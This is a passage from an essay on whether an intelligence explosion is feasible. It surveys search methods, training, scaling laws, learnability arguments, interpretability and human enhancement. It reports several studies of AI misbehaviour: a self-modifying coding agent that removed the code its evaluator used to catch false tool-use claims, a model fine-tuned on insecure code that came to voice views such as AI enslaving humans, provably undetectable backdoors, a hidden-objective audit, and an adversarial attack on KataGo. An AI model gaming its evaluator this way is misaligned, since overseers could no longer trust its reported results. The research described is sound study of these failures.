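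The paper gives the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though these inputs multiply to at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. In a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations, or close to 10³⁴ per second for a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest AI training runs of 2025 used fewer than 10²⁷ operations in total.

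But engineers would not have to repeat all of this. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals reproduce, and much selection acts on unrelated traits such as resistance to parasites. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that need far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no good basis for choosing among those figures. The calculation therefore shows that simply copying evolution would take too much computation, but gives little indication of how much a well-designed search would need.

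### Checkers and chess

Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him, scored positions using 16 weighted features at a time from a list of 38. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play by comparing the immediate score of a position with the score it got from looking several moves ahead. Its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed during play. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights and the contest continued. When Alpha kept losing, the program made a large change to Alpha's weights so that it wouldn't stay stuck.

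Samuel reported in 1959 that his checkers program needed only 8 to 10 hours of play to learn to play better than he did, but he could not get it to invent good new features. In 1966 two of the world's best players beat it in all eight games.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) needed no list of features. It started from random play and improved in a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it explores hundreds of continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win.
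2. A training procedure adjusts the network so that its suggestions become more like the moves the search preferred, and its estimates more like the actual results.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which then find better moves.

David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It learned so quickly partly because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to run 44 million games in nine hours. People had supplied the rules, the network structure and the search method, but no chess strategy.

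Games suit this method unusually well. Checking who won under the rules takes almost no effort, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Someone who wants a better computer chip or a better scientist has no test as easy to use.

### Searching through programs

Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gets around this by using language models, which have learned from human code what a sensible change looks like. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, it works as follows:

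1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with some other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program, scores it and adds promising results to the database.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

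AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals from its language model, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. The language model doesn't change during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar system to look for large grids of ones and zeros that avoid certain patterns, and it contrasts keeping the model fixed with methods that retrain it on each problem.

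The best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the new one. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to multiply larger grids. Strassen's method is so useful because it allows this. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

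Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year, add practical results. Some examples from all three accounts:

| Task | What counts as better | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | Larger sum of radii | From 2.6340 to 2.6358 |
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Less wasted capacity | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
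| Multiplication code for training Gemini, Google's language model | Shorter running time | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Improving a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | Fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | 30% fewer |
| Improving a model that plans power flow in electricity grids | More workable solutions | From 14% to over 88% of cases |

Anyone can check the mathematical results, but the other results are Google's own figures. The Gemini result is a small example of recursive self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. Google also uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve became generally available to cloud customers in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025, later updated).

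The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, searches for improvements to a coding agent that edits its own code. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's older proposal for a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests, which avoided the Löbian obstacle but didn't guarantee that a change was good. The agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. It edits that code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If the new version still works, it joins an archive from which the system picks agents to modify next, including some with low scores.

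After 80 rounds, the best agent completed 50% of a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it compared several attempted repairs before choosing one. People had chosen the tasks, the rules for picking parent agents and the language model, and these stayed the same throughout. Since the language model does most of the reasoning, the experiment improved the agent's tools and methods more than its ability to reason.

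Later in 2025 Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well the parents' descendants have done. The intelligence explosion argument requires machines that are good at producing better successors, and a test of ordinary programming may not identify them.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the complexity of these systems contributes to their performance. The simplest alternative it tested was to ask a language model for many separate programs and keep the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of nine mathematical problems. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully raised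 this to six. Other teams have also reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

How people set up the problem made more difference. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Results also depended on the advice in the instructions. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle packing in all three runs with expert advice, but in only one with minimal advice.

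*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. People still have to plan the space of options and the evaluator, but they leave the design to the search. This planning is usually a much smaller job than planning the design, though it can require a deep understanding of the problem.

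### Tests that are slow, noisy or easy to fool

The time each test takes limits the speed of a search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) looks for a better bound on how the work of multiplying grids of numbers grows with their size, and each test takes about five hours on one graphics processor. A thousand tests in a row would take seven months. Running many at once helps, but each new round has to wait for scores from the last. Another way to save time is to give every candidate a quick test and run the full test only on those that pass. Even so, one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, and Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require experiments by hand. The most direct way to test a new method for building large AI systems is to build one with it, but this is so expensive that researchers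 usually try ideas on small systems first and hope that the results carry over.

Noisy scores cause a different problem, because a search that keeps the highest scorer tends to favor lucky candidates. If 50 candidates can each answer half of all possible questions and each takes a 100-question test, the top scorer will get about 61% on average, though it is no better than the rest. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when programs searched for better ways to use a language model on competition mathematics. The winners' scores fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking its most common answer lost only about five points and did better than the winners on the new questions. Retesting the most promising fifth of candidates on more questions removed much of the problem.

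Candidates can also exploit the evaluator. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would not falsely claim to have used tools. The evaluator detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, so the evaluator could no longer detect false claims.

Some loopholes are easy to close. An encryption program can run faster if it doesn't have to be correct, so the search in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) keeps only programs that give correct results. Rounding errors can make a mathematical result look better than it is, so *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* checks the final answer separately in exact fractions. But people can close only the loopholes they notice, and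 a more capable search is likely to find more loopholes.

### When checking is harder than designing

It is easy to check that one arrangement of the circles fits, but much harder to check that no better one exists, because that takes a proof covering every possible arrangement. Likewise, a programmer can confirm in seconds that a program works on a thousand inputs but may never be able to show that it works on every input. Checking a new medicine often takes longer than designing it. A chemist can draw a plausible molecule in minutes, but finding out whether it is safe and effective takes years of trials.

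Some qualities of a mind are easier to check than others. People can check proofs they could never have found and time programs they could never have written, so a search can go well beyond human ability in these areas. Nobody has a quick test for good judgement about events decades away, or for whether a machine will behave well when no one is watching. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program, but someone then has to check that the model grades them well.

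The first step towards an intelligence explosion requires a better designer of machines, and people can partly test for one by scoring its designs. Chips and short programs can be scored fairly easily and objectively, but scoring a mind requires a test of intelligence, and the search will select for whatever that test measures.

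## Training systems whose inner workings nobody designed

People can also score a machine's answers to trillions of small questions, rather than scoring whole minds, and adjust the machine slightly after each batch. This process, called training, produces nearly all of today's most capable AI systems. The people who train a system choose its learning method without writing down what it learns.

### The child machine

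Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker way, and since an adult's mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, he proposed to write a program for a child's mind and teach it the rest. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

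Turing did not expect anyone to write a good child program at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought the experimenter's method would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

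Turing also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher would therefore need another way to communicate with the machine, such as language. Turing wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

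### How people make a large model

A large language model takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. People make one roughly as follows:

1. They choose an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations and where the adjustable numbers, or *weights*, go. Most current models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.
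2. They collect and filter data, usually trillions of tokens of text and computer code.
3. They choose an objective. The usual one is to give a high probability to whichever token really came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its *loss* is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69.
4. They decide how much computing to pay for.
5. A training program sets the weights to random values, runs the model on a batch of text and works out the average loss, *L*.
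6. For every weight *w*, the program calculates how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly. It then moves *w* a small step the other way: *w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
7. The program repeats steps 5 and 6 on new text, often hundreds of thousands of times.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks that a computer can check.

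Backpropagation, the method in step 6, is why training succeeds where Ashby's random search would take longer than the age of the universe. Testing a trillion weights one at a time to learn which way to move each would take a trillion runs of the model. Backpropagation finds all the directions at once, with about twice the work of a single run.

The code people write to train a language model takes up far less space than the weights that training produces. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program that can train a small language model, has about 300 lines of code for the model and 300 for the training loop, though it relies on large general-purpose libraries. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 billion bytes at four bits each. A leading developer needs far more code than Karpathy, mainly to keep thousands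 of chips working together. But even if that code were as long as Linux's, the weights would take up hundreds of times as much space.

Nearly all of the extra information comes from the data. Moonshot trained the base model for Kimi K2.5 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to finish that much text. Turing was therefore right that the program could be short, but he badly underestimated the education, which he assumed would take about as much work as a human child's.

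Training answers much of the planning objection, which is based on the assumption that people must plan whatever they build. The builders of a language model plan its architecture and training procedure, both of which divide into parts that small teams can understand, but they do not plan its trillion weights. Finding a good architecture and procedure still took decades of experiment.

### Predicting performance without a mechanism

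Builders who don't understand how a system works might seem unable to predict whether a bigger one will be better. In his sceptical mid-2010s essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh observed that machine learning methods often plateau on a task, after which further tweaking doesn't help. Deep learning at the time had improved largely through more data and bigger networks. The learning algorithms had not improved themselves, and people had improved them only with difficulty.

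Researchers then found that the benefit of more data and bigger networks follows a regular curve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Such a formula is called a *scaling law*. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. With about the same amount of computation, DeepMind could instead train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94.

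Hoffmann's team built the smaller model, Chinchilla, which was still several times larger than most of the models used to fit the formula. It did better than Gopher on almost every test they ran, including an exam covering 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%. The formula has no terms for grammar, facts or how a network represents them.

Later work corrected the formula but kept the approach. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants did not fit the data well, though their own estimates led to similar advice about how much data to use. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

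Predicting loss is much easier than predicting what a model will be able to do. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of attempts. At 95% it will finish 36%, and at 99% it will finish 82%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the underlying skill improved smoothly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing measures like this one. That explains past jumps, but a developer who doesn't know which steps a task involves still can't predict when a model will manage it.

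Data may also run short. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Since late 2024 developers have made large gains in other ways, especially by training models on problems whose answers can be checked and letting them work longer before they answer. Neither Hoffmann's formula nor its corrections cover those gains.

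### Whether imitation has a human ceiling

The constant 1.69 in the formula is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A model that reached this loss would imitate human text perfectly, and one might expect an imitator to be no better than the people it imitates. This can be proved for a model that gives each answer exactly as often as a group of equally represented people would. The average quality of its answers equals the group's average, so it cannot exceed the average of the group's best member.

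But a model does not have to answer in those proportions. Suppose in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest are split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Developers can adjust a model between these extremes with a setting called *temperature*, *τ*. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *τ* = 0.5, the chance of the best move is 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%.

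Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024) with networks of 50 million weights that learned from records of human chess games. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. It received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature close to zero, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of roughly 1,500. Low temperature raised the 1,000-limit network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where weak players blunder.

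The network that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary less in their choices, so their mistakes cancel out less. They also warn that their result shows a network removing errors and is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

A model can also combine what different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. They first looked at how a model can remove the experts' errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model that learned from all of them answered over 80% of questions correctly.

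Shared mistakes do not cancel in this way, so a model needs to follow the people who know the subject. Imagine a lawyer who is right 90% of the time about law and 10% about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. Each is right half the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies their proportions is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time in both fields. If they write equally about everything, the model is right only 50% of the time. In the general case of two experts, Abreu and colleagues proved that such a model can beat both only if

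average of (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) > 0

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question and *g* is the share of the text on it that each expert wrote. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Harder questions require facts that no single expert has. One expert may know who the mayor of a town is, and another may know whom that person married, but neither can name the mayor's spouse. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. A person with access to both experts could have done the same, so these experiments are stronger evidence that a model can exceed its individual sources than that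 it can exceed people as a group. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

*Reinforcement learning* can in principle go further, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. It attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Mathematical proofs suit this method well. In Varoquaux's description, a model trained on many proofs proposes steps, and proof-checking software supplies the reward by rejecting invalid ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, with help from a geometry program. People had translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on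 one of them, much longer than contestants get.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had applied reinforcement learning to a model trained mainly to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's success rate on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Turing's limit on rewards applies here, because a pass or fail carries little information, especially if the model nearly always fails. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can learn from that success, but one that succeeds once in a trillion attempts will in practice learn nothing. Pretraining on human text makes the model succeed often enough to learn from rewards.

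Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the original models eventually solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On their account, training mostly made the models reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year that longer training on more varied tasks did produce solutions the original model never found. Greater reliability alone could still lead to large improvements, because a model that reliably solves problems it used to solve once in a thousand attempts can start on harder ones. AlphaZero shows how much a system can improve by repeating this cycle when the rules of a game determine whether it has succeeded.

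### Results in 2026

The best recent evidence that models trained on human work can exceed it comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI then declared the test too easy to be useful. Very few mathematicians, if any, could do as well in so many fields. But people wrote the problems and knew the answers, so the score does not show that the model is better than the best specialist in each field.

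New mathematics would be stronger evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that software can check, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. A checked proof is certainly valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement it proves is new and interesting.

Models have also outperformed experts at persuasion, which no software can grade. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

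Other results from the same year are at or below the human level. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules players must discover for themselves, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that manages the model's memory in ways OpenAI designed. The gap between Astra and people may therefore be partly due to the tools around the model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test in which agents running on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 were given two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

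So people have already used training to produce systems that are better than experts at some demanding intellectual work, which the strong reading of the planning objection rules out. These systems are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because they are not better than people at every kind of intellectual work.

### The claim that learning a mind is intractable

Some researchers think further progress of this kind can't lead to a humanlike mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning human-like cognition from data is *intractable*, meaning that the resources required grow explosively as situations become more complex. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

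They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She needs to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, such that for a random situation *s*

Pr[*A*(*s*) is something a person might do] ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is an advantage over random choice that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too quickly. Her method is allowed to fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their proof that it is intractable runs roughly as follows:

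1. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each with a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so on the usual assumptions no efficient method can solve it.
3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
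4. Give her method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
5. Run it several times, test the resulting programs on new pairs and keep the best one.
6. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
7. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts step 2. So no such method exists.

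Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that step 4 does not follow. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources label strings with a cryptographic code that nobody expects a learner to break. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regular patterns. If the method only has to work on data with that structure, it may fail on the pairs in step 4, and the proof then reaches no contradiction.

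Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by applying the proof to other tasks. It would show that computers cannot learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, which computer scientists already knew.

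Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a code is to break. People can follow complicated procedures, including ones that encrypt messages, but they usually need pen and paper, and a learner that also sees the working has a much easier problem. If the data leaves out the working or a secret key, we can infer little about intelligence from a failure to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and nobody else has proved it either.

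Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to arguments of this type in general, without discussing this one. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet people have solved an example with 85,900 cities exactly, and have come within 0.05% of the best route through 1.9 million. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't get round van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem already applies to learners that need only do slightly better than chance. But a learner specialised to the structure of human behaviour can get round it by ignoring the cases that make the general problem hard. Walsh accepted a similar point about worst cases in his essay, though he expected that even a superhuman machine's shortcuts would fail on some problems.

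Evidence from chess also counts against applying the theorem to human behaviour. Maia, a chess program that learned to imitate people, predicts a player's exact move about half the time, while a random choice among thirty or so legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that chess positions can be described briefly and precisely, and that their result concerns what happens as situations become more complex. They expect systems that seem human-like to fail under rigorous testing, and many have, but those failures could have other causes, such as too little data.

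Even if the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is sound, it would leave open a route to the intelligence explosion. They extend their claim to separate abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, but they still define success as matching what people do. Good's argument requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and such a machine would not have to behave like a person. AlphaZero, for example, learned nothing from human play and often chose moves that surprised grandmasters.

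### What missing understanding costs

People who train a system without understanding how it works can miss serious weaknesses in it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go, is far stronger than any human player. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to form a large loop of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Nobody had noticed this weakness in years of ordinary play. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15.

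The weakness was also hard to fix. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including training KataGo against the known attack, and new attacking programs beat all three. Turing had assumed that an experimenter would trace the cause of a weakness and then fix it. In a network with millions or billions of weights, developers usually can't find the cause, so they add training examples and hope the network generalises from them correctly.

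A trained model can also generalise in the wrong way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Yet about 20% of the resulting model's answers to a set of unrelated questions expressed harmful views, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this by accident.

Ruling out a failure is even harder, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's trainer can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will detect. The proof assumes a dishonest trainer, but it means that no amount of ordinary testing can certify every network.

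*Interpretability* researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it is doing. They have fully explained some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. It used a method based on sines and cosines that nobody had taught it.

Large models are much harder to study, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers deal with this by training another network to separate the model's activity into *features* that are each easier to interpret. In 2024 a team at Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

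In 2025 the Anthropic team traced how features influence one another in a later model. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer and separately worked out its last digit, then combined the two. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's own explanation is therefore not a reliable substitute for examining its internal computation. The team said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

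These methods can already help find faults. In another Anthropic experiment in 2025, researchers deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that features of this type were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it moved some of its effort to other approaches. Researchers can now explain particular behaviours of large models, and sometimes change them, but they cannot yet show that a large model lacks a particular fault.

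## Raising human intelligence by biology and technology

Search and training let people build machines they could not have planned, but don't increase how much people can plan. People might raise that limit by making the designers more intelligent, as Good and Vinge both suggested.

Most of the evidence concerns IQ. Test publishers set the average score to 100 and the standard deviation to 15, so about 2% of people score above 130. IQ is only a rough guide to how well someone can design machines. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that among people who had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test by age 13, the higher scorers later earned more patents and published more scientific papers, even compared with others who had similar degrees.

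### Education and practice

Education is the best-supported way to raise intelligence. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, depending on how researchers measure the effect. Norway provided an unusually good test because its towns raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared young men from before and after the change and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year.

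Getting this result did not require a theory of the brain. But the people who design AI systems usually already have about twenty years of education, and another year of study would take a year from their careers. The gain from education may also be narrower than it looks. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took other tests at about 70. Those with more education did better on particular tests, but education did not seem to have raised the general ability that affects performance on all of them.

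Removing harms such as lead poisoning and iodine deficiency raises average scores too. This mostly helps people whom the harm had held back. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, calls ending lead poisoning a priority but does not expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence much. (Benson-Tilsen used to work on AI safety and now promotes research on genetic enhancement.)

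Practice can teach people larger chunks for one kind of material, which can look like a direct increase in the planning limit. In a 1980 study by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student practised remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember about six, so his short-term memory had not grown.

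Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on computerised memory training in 2016. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but the review found no convincing evidence that their reasoning improved.

### Drugs and brain implants

Some healthy people take stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) in the hope of thinking better. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled trials of single doses, whose effects last for hours. Modafinil improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, which would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale. Dexamphetamine had no clear effect.

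Even these small gains may not carry over to hard problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of these three drugs and a placebo on different days, then set them knapsack problems, in which a person looks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked for longer and tried more moves but chose the moves less well, so the extra effort evidently didn't help them keep track of more at once. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

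*Brain–computer interfaces* use electrodes to record from neurons or stimulate them. They have restored lost abilities to some paralysed people. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. A computer used signals from 256 electrodes in his brain to turn his attempts at speech into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. Neuralink's first patient, who had 1,024 electrodes, learned to select targets on a screen at about 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using an ordinary mouse.

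Neither patient could do anything that a healthy person can't. Vinge had hoped to add a channel of about a million bits a second, but a faster connection may not help much, because the bottleneck may be inside the brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about 10 bits a second.

Some implants do act on thinking itself. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, while patients with epilepsy did a memory task. They then stimulated the same area with patterns that a model associated with successful remembering. Scores rose by about a third. The trial was small and many of the patients already had memory problems, so it doesn't show that an implant can improve a healthy memory beyond its normal range.

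Programmers of such a device also have to know what it should compute. A speech decoder can learn from examples, because its developers know which words the patient was trying to say. But as Benson-Tilsen points out, nobody knows how to write code whose output would help neurons solve a difficult problem. He thinks it is more promising to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the new links. He guesses that linking parts of one brain would take more than a million connections to have a major effect. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and he says electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

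### Choosing among embryos

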